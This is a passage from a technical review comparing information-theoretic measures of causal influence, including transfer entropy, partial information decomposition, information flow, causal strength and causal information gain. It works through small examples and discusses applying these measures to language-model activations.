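From the same starting values, this system produces the same recordings as the first. With one step of history, T(X → Y) is again 1 bit, although X now has no influence on Y. One step of history gives the right answer for the first system and the wrong one for the second, and full history does the reverse. Since the recordings are identical, no measure computed from them can give the right answer for both systems.

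Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, warn that including too little history can produce false positives and even reverse the apparent direction of influence. They advise including enough of the past to make the prediction as good as possible, but this also hides the influence between the two copiers.

Noise makes transfer entropy positive here, but Janzing and colleagues point out that its size is still misleading. Suppose one copy in ten goes wrong. X's last value then carries 0.53 bits about Y's next value. Y's value from two steps earlier predicts that next value a little less well, because two copying errors can come between them. Transfer entropy is only the extra information X provides, 0.21 bits. If one copy in a hundred goes wrong, the link is more reliable and X's last value carries 0.92 bits about Y's next value, but transfer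 entropy falls to 0.06 bits.

For linear systems, Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, derive the size of this effect. They start from the response of Y when X fluctuates by a typical amount, measured as a variance relative to the noise in Y. In a system of two variables where X drives Y, the Granger measure F equals

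F = response × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. The regression without X makes up for part of the loss by putting more weight on Y's past, which is correlated with X. If the response is 3 and the correlation is zero, transfer entropy is ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit. With a correlation of 0.9, F drops from 3 to 0.57 and transfer entropy to 0.33 bits, although Y responds to X exactly as strongly as before.

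Conditioning on further variables can only widen this gap. Cattafesta and colleagues studied resting brain scans of 10 people, with each brain divided into 80 regions. They found that the Granger measure was 39.4% below the response when they conditioned only on the receiving region, and 73.0% below when they conditioned on all the other regions too. They estimated the response from a linear model fitted to the same scans, without stimulating anyone's brain, so the figures compare two measures computed from one model and don't test either against the brain's actual connections.

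### Exclusive OR

In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) define information flow from X to Y as information in Y's present whose only cause is X's past. They argue that transfer entropy can overstate this flow and can also miss real influence. Their examples use exclusive OR (⊕), which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match.

In the first example, X is a fresh coin toss at every step, Y starts with a coin toss, and

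Y_t = X_{t−1} ⊕ Y_{t−1}

The pasts of X and Y together determine Y_t, but neither alone provides any information about it. The one bit of information about Y_t therefore belongs to the two pasts jointly. Transfer entropy attributes all of it to X, because the definition takes Y's past into account first. T(X → Y) is then 1 bit, as though X sent Y one bit at every step. If we took X's past into account first, the whole bit would seem to come from Y.

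X does influence Y in this system, since flipping X_{t−1} always flips Y_t. The 1 bit is therefore good evidence of influence, but treating it as information from X alone is a mistake.

The second example moves the result into a third series:

Z_t = X_{t−1} ⊕ Y_{t−1}

X and Y are now both fresh coin tosses, and together they determine Z. But neither gives any information about Z without the other, and Z's own past gives none either. T(X → Z) and T(Y → Z) are therefore both 0, and a researcher who drew arrows only where transfer entropy was positive would not draw one from X or Y to Z.

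Transfer entropy also fails, less severely, on some rules other than exclusive OR. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, worked through all 16 rules that turn two binary inputs into one output. For AND, where Z is 1 only if both inputs were 1, Z has 0.81 bits of entropy when the inputs are fair coin flips. The transfer entropy from each input is 0.31 bits, which leaves 0.19 bits unaccounted for. If one of the inputs is Z's own previous value, that value is credited with 0.31 bits and the outside input with 0.5, although the rule treats them alike. Eight of the 16 rules behave like this. Transfer entropy does worse on exclusive OR and its opposite, and it is correct only for the six rules whose output depends on one input or neither.

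### Common drivers and indirect chains

Suppose W is a fresh coin toss at every step, X copies it after one step, and Y copies it after two. Then X_{t−1} and Y_t are copies of the same toss, and Y's past contains only older tosses. T(X → Y) is therefore 1 bit, even though X has no effect on Y.

In a chain where Z copies X and Y copies Z, the past of X determines Y's next value, and T(X → Y) is again 1 bit. X does affect Y here, but only through Z, so an arrow straight from X to Y would show a direct connection that doesn't exist.

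Schreiber noted that researchers could exclude a known common driver by conditioning on it as well. Causation entropy makes this part of the definition:

C(X → Y) = I(Y_t; past of X | past of Y, past of the other series)

Causation entropy is 0 in both examples when the other series include W or Z. In *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy*, Sun, Taylor and Bollt (2014) prove that the direct causes of a series are the smallest set of series that maximizes causation entropy. They use the theorem to build an efficient search that first adds likely causes and then removes the superfluous ones.

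The theorem assumes that the system's next state depends only on its present one. It also assumes that once we know a series' direct causes, the rest of the system adds no information about that series' next value. An unrecorded common driver would violate this second assumption. Finally, each direct cause must have a visible effect regardless of what we know about the others. Exclusive OR violates this condition because X alone makes no visible difference to Z.

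When we condition on Y as well as on Z's own past, causation entropy does detect the influence of X on Z, and assigns it 1 bit. It also assigns 1 bit to Y, so the two sources together get 2 bits for an outcome that has only 1. James and colleagues object that this again assigns joint information to a single source. Causation entropy also fails for the two copiers. Y's full past already predicts its next value perfectly, so conditioning on more series can't reveal the influence of X.

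### What conditioning removes and what it adds

Schreiber's hope was that conditioning on Y's past would subtract whatever X and Y merely had in common. Conditioning does subtract that, but it can also add information, as it did for the two coins and the record of whether they matched. James and colleagues separate the two effects with a framework called partial information decomposition. It splits the information that two sources, A and B, carry about a target into four parts. Redundant information is available from either source, each source may have unique information that the other lacks, and synergistic information is available only from both together. The parts must satisfy three equations:

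I(A; Y) = redundant + unique to A

I(B; Y) = redundant + unique to B

I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives

I(A; Y | B) = unique to A + synergistic

If A is the past of X and B is the past of Y, the left-hand side is transfer entropy, which therefore equals the unique information from X plus the synergistic information from X and Y. When two series copy each other, either past gives the full bit, so the information is all redundant and conditioning removes it. In the first exclusive OR example, the bit is all synergistic, so conditioning adds it. In the second, the synergy is between X and Y, but the calculation of T(X → Z) includes only the pasts of X and Z, so it misses the bit.

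James and colleagues suggest that unique information might work as a measure of flow if there were a way to quantify it. But it would still fail when X and Y have a common driver. If X copies a coin flip and Y copies the same flip later, X's past contains the bit and Y's past does not, so the bit is unique to X even though X has no effect on Y.

There is also no agreed way to measure unique information. James and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no measure was broadly accepted. This was still the case in October 2026, when Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, advised researchers to choose a measure to suit their data and their problem. The decomposition has four unknowns (the redundant information, the unique information from each input, and the synergy) but only three equations. With AND, each input carries 0.31 bits about the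 output, and both together carry 0.81. If the redundant information is r, each input has 0.31 − r of unique information and the synergy is 0.19 + r. Every value of r between 0 and 0.31 satisfies the equations. One common convention sets r to the smaller of the amounts the two inputs carry individually, which is 0.31 here. Neither input then has any unique information, even though the inputs are independent coin tosses.

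Published measures give conflicting answers in an example from *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025). Several assign no unique information to either source. Three others assign some, but two of these make the redundancy zero and the third makes it negative.

The disagreement may never go away, because some of the properties people want from a measure are incompatible. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, consider three that ordinary mutual information has:

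- no amount is negative;
- information about a pair of targets equals the information about one plus the information about the other once the first is known;
- relabelling the values changes nothing.

They prove that no decomposition can have all three.

A later proposal, *Modes of Information Flow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018), uses a test from cryptography. Information counts as X's own contribution only if two people, one seeing X's past and the other Y's present, could agree on a key that stays secret from an eavesdropper who sees Y's past. In practice, the test uses an upper limit, found by scrambling Y's past in whatever way makes the conditional mutual information smallest. This limit is 1 bit when Y copies X and 0 for exclusive OR. It is also 0 for the two series that copy each other, because it can't exceed transfer entropy, which is 0 there. The method separates kinds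 of predictive information more cleanly, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if somebody changed X.

### Predictive transfer and causal effect

Lizier and Prokopenko (2010), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, had already argued that the fault was in how people interpret transfer entropy. They said people were confusing predictive transfer, which is how much knowing the source helps to predict the destination's next state, with causal effect, which is how much changing the source would alter that state. Transfer entropy measures predictive transfer. For causal effect they use information flow, Ay and Polani's measure based on intervention.

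They compared the two on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update at once by the same rule. Under rule 54, which they studied most closely, a cell flips if at least one of its two neighbours is 1 and otherwise stays the same. Most of the row settles into a background that repeats every four steps. Disturbances called gliders travel across this background and collide, and researchers have long described them as carrying information.

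Lizier and Prokopenko ran 10,000 cells for 600 steps and measured the influence of each cell on its right-hand neighbour. With 16 steps of history, average transfer entropy was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when they also conditioned on the neighbour on the other side. Information flow averaged 0.523 bits.

The difference comes largely from the background. A cell there repeats a fixed sequence, so its own past predicts its next state and transfer entropy almost vanishes, as it does for the two copiers. But a single cell could not produce a four-step cycle without its neighbours, and changing a neighbour would change the cell. Information flow is therefore about as high in the background as in the gliders. Transfer entropy is much higher in the gliders, because an arriving glider breaks the cell's repeating pattern and only the neighbouring cell helps predict the change. At single points in the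 gliders, transfer entropy reached 7.93 bits, while information flow never exceeded 1.07 bits anywhere.

Lizier and Prokopenko regard both results as correct. Information flow describes which cells can affect which, and transfer entropy describes where new information travels along those connections. A researcher studying what the automaton computes could reasonably care more about the gliders than about the fact that every cell follows the same rule.

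They also measured transfer entropy between cells two places apart. No influence can cross two cells in one step, but the values were nearly as high, up to 6.00 bits at single points, because the distant cell was correlated with the one in between. They conclude that researchers should first establish the causal sources, by intervention where possible, and only then use transfer entropy to describe the information transferred from them.

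This is a sound defence of transfer entropy as a quantity, but under it the measure can't establish influence, because we must know the causal sources before we can interpret its value as transfer. It also leaves part of the dispute with James and colleagues open. In the first exclusive OR example, X is a genuine cause of Y, so Lizier and Prokopenko's rule lets us call the 1 bit transfer from X. They always count what a series' own past contributes before they count its other sources, so they assign redundant information to the past and synergistic information to the outside source. This convention is consistent, but counting in a different order would divide the same bit differently.

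### Layers, tokens and turns

A language model has no single time axis. A researcher could treat its layers, the tokens it reads and writes, or the turns of a conversation as time steps. Few researchers have applied transfer entropy to a model's activations on any of these axes.

Layers are the most natural choice of time steps for following a computation, but they produce the same failure as the two copiers. Here the residual stream is the receiving series, and the updates that the layers add to it are the source. The stream before a layer, taken at every token position, completely determines that layer's update. The update therefore adds 0 bits about the stream after the layer, so transfer entropy is 0 at every layer, however much the update changes the model's output. Conditioning on less of the stream would give a positive value, but that value would depend on what the researcher left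 out.

*Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that a related quantity is small, meaning that once a layer's activation is known, the previous layer's activation adds little information about the next layer's. This assumption describes how information passes through whole layers and doesn't identify which features in them matter.

When tokens are treated as time, common drivers become the main problem. When a model reads a fixed text, attention heads in the same layer can't affect one another, because each reads only what lower layers have written. But if one head reacts to an opening bracket immediately and another reacts one token later, transfer entropy from the first to the second can be positive. The text drives both, just as the coin W drove X and Y. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) also treats tokens as time and interprets next-token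 prediction as a form of Granger causality, but it presents a theory of how models predict text and doesn't measure their activations.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) treats posts in an online thread as turns. It estimates how much one person influences another by comparing how well a language model predicts the second person's next post with and without the first person's earlier posts. The model is the instrument for measuring influence between people.

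Researchers can check transfer entropy directly on small artificial networks whose wiring they know. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami used simulated evolution to produce circuits of binary neurons that detect motion or locate sounds. Of 100 attempts at each task, 98 produced a perfect motion detector and 71 a perfect sound locator. They recorded the neurons' activity and compared transfer entropy with the true connections. Transfer entropy missed some real influences and indicated others that did not exist, and its error rate depended strongly on the task. That rate would therefore be hard to estimate in advance without knowing the wiring.

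The closest work on language models uses information decomposition over time instead of transfer entropy. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, had models write 100-token responses to prompts from six task categories. They recorded the size of every attention head's output at each token, then estimated the synergy and redundancy between each pair of heads. Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in early and late layers the most redundant. In a model with copies saved throughout training, this pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually.

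Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recognised that these results were purely observational, so they also intervened. Removing heads in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' output more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads.

The interventions show that the selected heads matter to the output, but not that they matter because of their synergy. The selected heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads come from the whole model, so the difference in their effects could be due to depth. The synergy values also depend on the convention that sets redundancy to the smaller single-source amount, as Riedl and Rosas report. Finally, this analysis would treat two head outputs of equal size as the same, even though they can point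 in different directions and so carry different features.

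## How can causal influence be measured in bits?

Two systems can produce identical recordings even though X affects Y in only one of them, so a measure of influence needs something that recordings don't contain. Researchers usually get it by intervening on X and seeing what happens to Y. If X is 0 or 1 and Y is a number, the simplest measure is the average causal effect:

E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

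The average causal effect only detects changes in the average of Y. If Y is always 0 when X is set to 0, and is equally likely to be −10 or 10 when X is set to 1, the average causal effect is zero. It also can't be computed when Y is a category, such as the next word a language model produces. Measures in bits work in both cases because they compare whole probability distributions. Several such measures exist, and they can give different results for the same system.

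### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare the problem to tracing where a river's water goes. Hydrologists add a dye that doesn't occur in the river and look for it downstream. To trace information, Ay and Polani inject randomness that is unrelated to anything else in the system and look for it in other variables. The analogy is imperfect because amounts of information don't add up the way amounts of water do, so they replace the value of X completely instead of adding a little noise to it.

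The information flow from X to Y is the mutual information between them in the following experiment. We draw a value x with the frequencies X normally has, but ignore whatever normally determines X. We then force X to take that value, let everything else run, and record Y. In symbols:

I(X → Y) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y p(y | do(x)) log₂ [p(y | do(x)) / p*(y)]

where p*(y) = Σ_x′ p(x′) p(y | do(x′)) is the distribution of Y over the whole experiment. Without the do's, this would be ordinary mutual information. With them, a common cause of X and Y can't contribute, because X no longer depends on it.

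In the adding network, the flow from the idle first unit to the output is 0. The flow from the second unit is 4.35 bits, which is the output's entire entropy. When two series copy each other, the flow from one series to the other's next value is 1 bit. If each series instead flips its own last value, the recordings can be identical, but that flow is 0. Transfer entropy is 0 in both cases.

We may also want to know how X affects Y while a third variable Z is held fixed. Ay and Polani call this the flow from X to Y imposing Z:

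I(X → Y | do(Z)) = Σ_z p(z) Σ_x p(x | do(z)) Σ_y p(y | do(x, z)) log₂ [p(y | do(x, z)) / p*(y | z)]

Here p*(y | z) = Σ_x′ p(x′ | do(z)) p(y | do(x′, z)). We force Z to a value z, then force X to each of its values as often as X would take that value with Z fixed at z. We compute the mutual information between X and Y for that z, and average over z.

Suppose a source sends two fair bits to a receiver, one directly and one through a relay. The flow from source to receiver is 2 bits. Imposing the relay's value blocks the relayed bit and leaves a flow of 1 bit. A positive flow from X to Y with Z imposed means that some causal path runs from X to Y without passing through Z. A flow of zero doesn't rule out such a path, because X may have had no room to vary or its effects may have averaged out.

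### Causal strength

Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of an arrow in the causal graph instead of the influence of a variable. They treat the arrow from X to Y as a wire, cut it, and feed the loose end with an independent copy of X. The copy takes each value as often as X does but is unrelated to the value X actually has. X keeps its usual relationship to Z, and anything else that reads X still gets the true value. If Y has only X and Z as direct causes, the distribution after the cut is

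p_cut(x, y, z) = p(x, z) Σ_x′ p(x′) p(y | x′, z)

Causal strength is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the normal distribution and this one:

strength(X → Y) = KL(p ‖ p_cut)

Anyone who knows how Y is computed can simulate the cut by shuffling the recorded values of X across samples and recomputing Y, leaving each sample's Z and any noise unchanged. In a neural network, this means running the model on one input while replacing the value on a single connection with the value recorded there for another, randomly chosen input.

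Janzing and colleagues illustrate the idea with a vaccine that older people request more often but that fails more often in them. X is whether a person decides to be vaccinated, Z is age and Y is infection. Cutting the arrow from X to Y means giving the same number of doses to people at random, regardless of their age or wishes. Causal strength measures how much this changes the joint distribution of age, decision and infection.

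Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), measures how much worse someone predicts Y when they have to guess X from Z instead of observing it. If Z always reveals X, they lose nothing, so I(X; Y | Z) is 0 even if Y depends entirely on X. Cutting the arrow from X to Y is different because it stops Y from receiving X's value, and knowing Z doesn't restore it.

### Causal information gain

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, ask how much more certain we can be about Y if we set X ourselves. We have to choose how often to set X to each value, and they call this choice the intervention protocol, p′(x). Causal information gain is the entropy of Y before the intervention minus its average entropy afterwards:

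gain(X → Y) = H(Y) − Σ_x p′(x) H(Y | do(X = x))

Their example is an ice-cream shop. Half of all days are warm, and the shop advertises on a quarter of days. Sales are low on cold days without advertising, high on warm days with it, and medium otherwise, so sales have an entropy of 1.41 bits. More people wear shorts when it is warm, so the number of people in shorts predicts sales. It has 0.56 bits of mutual information with sales, compared with 0.41 for advertising. An owner who relied on mutual information would therefore hand out shorts rather than advertise, even though shorts have no effect on sales.

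If the owner decides what people wear, the uncertainty about sales stays at 1.41 bits, so the gain is 0. If the owner decides whether to advertise, only the weather remains uncertain. That leaves 1 bit, so the gain is 0.41 bits. The protocol doesn't affect this gain, because 1 bit remains whether or not the shop advertises.

### Four small systems

Let W be a fair coin toss that X and Z both copy, and let Y follow one of the rules in the table. In the last row, X and Z are separate fair tosses instead. All values are in bits, and the gain is calculated with X set to 0 or 1 equally often.

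| Rule for Y | I(X; Y) | I(X; Y) given Z | Flow X → Y | Flow imposing Z | Causal strength of X → Y | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = Z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = X ⊕ Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Y = X ⊕ Z, with X and Z independent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The systems Y = X and Y = Z have the same observed distribution. In both, W, X, Y and Z are all 0 half the time and all 1 the other half, so X predicts Y perfectly but adds nothing once Z is known. Only the interventional measures differ between the two systems.

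To find the flow, we force X to 0 or 1 at random while Z continues to copy W. If Y = X, Y changes with X and the flow is 1 bit. If Y = Z, Y doesn't respond to X and the flow is 0. If Y is the exclusive OR of X and Z, the flow is also 0, because Z is still a fair coin and Y is 0 half the time whichever value we give X. But if we also hold Z fixed, Y equals X when Z is 0 and the opposite of X when Z is 1. X then determines Y completely, so the flow imposing Z is 1 bit.

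When Y = X and X and Z are copies, the values of X, Z and Y are 000 or 111, each with probability 1/2. After the cut, Y copies a fresh toss instead of X, so 000, 001, 110 and 111 each have probability 1/4. The two original combinations are now half as likely, so the causal strength, measured by the divergence, is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. When Y = Z, the rule doesn't use X, so the cut changes nothing. With exclusive OR, the strength is 1 bit in both rows because the cut doubles the number of possible combinations, from two to four when X and Z are copies and from four to eight when they are independent.

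When X and Z are copies, X ⊕ Z is always 0. A constant carries no information, so both observational measures are 0. But the output is constant only because X always matches Z, and it would vary if we cut the arrow. Similarly, when a heating system exactly offsets the weather, the room's temperature never changes, so it is uncorrelated with the heating even though the heating keeps it steady.

The gain in this row is negative because Y has no entropy until we intervene. Setting X breaks its match with Z and turns Y into a fair coin, which adds 1 bit of uncertainty. When X and Z are independent, Y is a fair coin before and after we set X, so the gain is 0. Under Y = X, setting X removes the whole bit of uncertainty about Y, and under Y = Z it removes none.

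Ay and Polani give another rule that produces the same observations as Y = X and Y = Z. Y copies X if X and Z agree, and tosses a coin if they don't. Without intervention, X and Z always agree, so the coin is never tossed. To compute the flow from X to Y imposing Z, we hold Z at 0 and set X to 0 and 1 equally often. If X is 0, Y is 0, and if X is 1, Y is a coin toss. Y is therefore 0 three-quarters of the time and has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Once X is known, the remaining uncertainty is 0 bits half the time and 1 bit the other half, an average of 0.5 bits. The flow is the difference, 0.31 bits. The same observed distribution is compatible with a flow of 0, 0.31 or 1 bit, depending on the rule that produced it.

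Causal strength for this rule is log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits. A result in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains why this differs from the flow imposing Z. For each pair of values x and z, we can measure how far the distribution of Y is from what it would be if we fixed z but drew X at random. This is 0.42 bits when x and z agree and 0.21 bits when they differ. The flow imposing Z averages these values as if X and Z were independent, so pairs that never normally occur get half the weight. Causal strength weights pairs by how often they normally occur, so it counts only the 0.42.

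Both calculations still depend on what Y would do if X and Z differed. Janzing and colleagues point out that if X and Z never differ, we can't learn this from observation, even when we know the causal graph. In a neural network, we can make them differ and see what the model does. But its response to a combination that doesn't normally occur may be weak evidence about how it normally works.

### Janzing's postulates

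Janzing and colleagues argue for causal strength by listing five properties that they think a measure should have:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the observed distribution must be compatible with the graph without those arrows.
- If the graph consists only of X → Y, the strength must equal I(X; Y).
- The strength of X → Y must depend only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
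- The strength of X → Y must be at least the conditional mutual information of X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, every subset of it must also have zero strength.

Causal strength has all five properties. For the two noisy copiers, for example, it equals the mutual information between X's last value and Y's next one, so, unlike transfer entropy, it rises as the copying becomes more reliable.

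Information flow lacks some of these properties. In the last row of the table, the flow from X to Y is 0, yet we can't delete the arrow. Without it, X would carry no information about Y once Z was known, and in fact X carries one bit. This breaks the requirements about zero strength and about a minimum.

Imposing Z solves that problem but violates the requirement that only Y's direct causes matter. Suppose X copies Z directly instead of copying W, which leaves the observed distribution and the rule for Y unchanged. Fixing Z now fixes X as well, so the flow with Z imposed falls from 1 bit to 0, both for Y = X and for exclusive OR, while causal strength remains 1 bit.

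This is a serious problem for neural networks, because the activations in one layer determine those in the next. If we fix all the activations in an earlier layer, the flow from any later feature is 0, no matter how much the output depends on that feature. Causal strength avoids this because it feeds in a copy that is independent of the earlier layer.

If we impose only the direct causes of X, the measured flow from X to Y can jump when the graph barely changes, as Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) show in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*. Suppose Y = X ⊕ Z, and Z has a very slight influence on X. We would impose Z and find a flow of about 1 bit. If that influence disappeared, Z would no longer be a cause of X, so we would stop imposing it and the flow would be 0.

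Janzing and colleagues don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy their postulates, and causal strength has some odd properties. Suppose a sender makes three copies of a fair bit and a receiver takes the majority. If we cut one arrow to the receiver and replace its input with a random bit, the other two copies still determine the majority, so each arrow has a strength of 0. Cutting two arrows gives 0.42 bits, and cutting all three gives 1 bit. Anyone who tested the arrows separately would conclude that the receiver doesn't use any of its inputs. By contrast, a single fair bit copied to ten receivers has a total strength of 10 bits across its arrows.

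Schamberg and colleagues object that causal strength can't measure a total effect. Their example is a contraceptive pill that directly raises the risk of thrombosis but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which is a risk factor. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill would make no difference to the risk, so its total effect should be zero. But under the postulate about subsets, a set of arrows can't have zero strength if any arrow in it has nonzero strength. Information flow from the pill to thrombosis would correctly be zero. The better measure therefore depends on whether we want the effect of a variable or the importance of one connection.

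None of these measures separates the information a variable adds from the information it passes on. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues illustrate this with three writers who each add a section to a document before handing it to the next. The second writer wrote only one section but could also have changed the first. Measures based on ordinary interventions count both sections as the second writer's influence. The 2021 paper proposes a measure of "intrinsic" contribution that counts only the randomness each variable adds. This works for the document example, but the hidden layers of a deterministic network add no randomness, so their intrinsic contribution would be zero and the measure would attribute everything to the inputs. To find out whether a network uses a feature, we need to count the information the feature passes on.

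### When setting X makes Y less predictable

Causal information gain can be negative, unlike information flow. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, give an example with no common causes. X is 1 one time in ten. If X is 0, Y is always 0, and if X is 1, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Y is therefore 1 5% of the time, so its entropy is 0.29 bits. If we set X to 0 and 1 equally often, an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about Y remains, so the gain is 0.29 − 0.5 = −0.21 bits.

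Gain and flow differ in their starting points. Gain compares the remaining uncertainty about Y with its entropy before we intervened. Flow compares it with the entropy of Y over the whole experiment, in which X varies at random. If both use the same protocol, then

gain = flow − (entropy of Y during the experiment − entropy of Y before it)

In this example, setting X to 1 more often raises the entropy of Y by 0.52 bits, from 0.29 to 0.81. The flow is 0.31 bits, so the gain is 0.31 − 0.52 = −0.21 bits. In the exclusive OR row with a gain of −1, the flow is 0 and the experiment adds 1 bit of entropy.

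Gain can also be zero when the effect is large. In an example from Schamberg and colleagues, Y is 1 with probability 10% if X is 0 and 80% if X is 1. X is 1 with probability 1/7, so without intervention Y is 1 with probability 20%. Setting X to 1 raises this to 80%. But probabilities of 20% and 80% give the same entropy, 0.72 bits, so the gain from setting X to 1 is exactly zero, even though the divergence between the two distributions is 1.2 bits. Simoes and colleagues construct a system in which X affects Y but the gain is zero under every protocol.

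Gain can also increase along a causal chain. Suppose X is a fair coin. If it lands heads, Y is "red" or "orange" with equal probability, and if it lands tails, Y is "blue". Z records only whether Y is a warm colour. Y has 1.5 bits of entropy and Z has 1 bit. If we always set X to heads, Y has 1 bit of entropy left and Z has none. The gain is therefore 0.5 bits for Y and 1 bit for Z, although X affects Z only through Y. Information flow can't increase along a simple chain like this, because it is ordinary mutual information in an experiment and so obeys the data-processing inequality.

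These results make gain a poor test of whether a network uses a feature, though they don't undermine it as a measure of what Simoes and colleagues designed it for, which is control in the sense of making an outcome more certain. A nonzero gain means that X affects Y, but X may still change Y completely when the gain is zero. For example, a feature that reliably switched a model from mostly answering to mostly refusing could have zero gain.

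### Factual and potential influence

Schamberg and colleagues consider the effect of a lottery on what people spend. Winning changes a person's spending enormously, but mutual information can't be larger than the entropy of either variable. If one person in a million wins, the entropy of whether a person wins is only about 0.00002 bits, so the lottery's influence on spending is at most that. This figure measures how much of the variation in people's spending is due to the lottery, not how much a winner's spending can be expected to change.

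For a graph with only X → Y, Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as factual influence because it depends on how often X actually takes each value. They contrast it with channel capacity, which measures potential influence. Capacity is the highest mutual information possible if we can choose how often X takes each value but Y's response to X stays the same. They prefer the factual measure because capacity can depend heavily on inputs that rarely or never occur, and the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate.

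A third option is to set every value of X equally often. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) defines effective information this way and traces it to work by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues. The result depends only on how Y responds to X. This choice is also common in practice. In *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) intervene with equal frequencies when they look for simplified variables that preserve control over an outcome.

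We can compare all three measures in the example where Y is 0 if X is 0 and a coin toss if X is 1. The mechanism stays the same, and only the distribution of X changes. When X equals 1 in 10% of cases, as it usually does, the flow is 0.19 bits. When X is 0 and 1 equally often, the flow is 0.31 bits. The capacity is 0.32 bits, which we reach by setting X to 1 in 40% of cases.

The gap can be much wider for features in a language model, because many are rarely active. A binary feature that is on for one input in a thousand in ordinary use has a flow of at most 0.011 bits, even if it determines the model's behaviour whenever it is on. Ranking features by flow would put it near the bottom. On test prompts that activate it half the time, its flow could reach 1 bit, but that figure wouldn't describe ordinary use.

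Schamberg and colleagues avoid averaging by computing an effect for each value of X:

effect(x → Y) = KL(p(y | do(x)) ‖ p*(y))

This compares the effect of setting X to x with what happens when X varies as usual. In their 20% and 80% example, setting X to 1 has an effect of 1.2 bits and setting it to 0 has an effect of 0.05 bits. The information flow is the average of these effects, weighted by 1/7 and 6/7, which is 0.22 bits. Reporting each effect with its frequency shows whether a small flow comes from a weak effect or a rare one.

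Activations are real-valued, and Janzing and colleagues note that if one continuous variable fully determines another, their mutual information and causal strength can both be infinite. The number of bits between two layers of a deterministic network may therefore reflect only how finely we round the activations. This problem doesn't arise if Y is the next token, because the flow then can't exceed the token's entropy.

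### Pairwise and joint influence

James and colleagues conjectured that Ay and Polani's measure has the same fault as transfer entropy: it doesn't distinguish the influence of one variable from the joint influence of several. They didn't work through a case, but we can test the conjecture with the last row of the table.

The conjecture is correct for the flow imposing the other variable. When X and Z are independent and Y = X ⊕ Z, the flow from X imposing Z is 1 bit, and so is the flow from Z imposing X. As with causation entropy, the two add up to more than the outcome's single bit. The flow from X imposing Z would also be 1 bit if Y copied X, so we can't tell from this number whether X controls Y alone or only jointly with Z. Causal strength has the same limitation, as it is 1 bit for each arrow and 1 bit for both together.

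If X and Z are independent and share no hidden causes with Y, setting them gives the same probabilities for Y as observing them. The information flow from X to Y with Z imposed then equals I(X; Y | Z), as causal strength does, so the objections to conditional mutual information apply to both measures.

The flow measured without imposing anything has the opposite fault. It is 0 for both X and Z, so it attributes the joint effect to neither, but it also doesn't show that there is a joint effect. However, Ay and Polani define flow between sets of variables too, and the flow from X and Z together is 1 bit. Since the two separate flows are 0, all of the influence is joint. The conjecture is right about any single flow, but several flows taken together can recover the distinction, at least for exclusive OR.

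For AND with independent inputs, the flows equal the observed mutual informations, so they don't determine the split between synergy and redundancy either. Interventions help only with redundancy that comes from correlated inputs. For example, if X and Z copy the same coin flip and Y = X, an observer finds the same bit about Y in both inputs, but the flow to Y is 1 bit from X and 0 from Z. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) addresses the joint part directly by decomposing effective information, which is calculated with all input combinations equally likely.

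In a language model, one feature might reverse the effect of another. If an experimenter changed the two features one at a time and pooled the results over many prompts, they could find no information flow from either. To detect the effect, they would have to hold one feature fixed while changing the other, or change both together. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of features.

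## When is observation alone enough?

The number of interventions needed to test combinations of features grows quickly, so it helps to know when recordings alone would give the same result. Recordings are enough under three conditions. We must know the causal order of the variables, so that we don't mistake an effect of X for one of its causes. We must record enough of the common causes of X and Y to remove their influence. And the recordings must contain every combination of values used in the calculation, a condition statisticians call overlap or positivity.

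If an experimenter assigns X at random, X and Y have no common causes, and p(y | do(x)) simply equals p(y | x). Otherwise we can use the back-door formula, which comes from Pearl:

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) p(u)

U stands for the variables we adjust for. X must not affect any of them, and together they must block every back-door path, meaning every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. For example, if W affects both X and Y, including W in U blocks the path through W. The back-door formula weights each value u by p(u), how common it is overall, while ordinary conditioning uses the same sum but weights u by p(u | x), how common it is among cases with that value of X.

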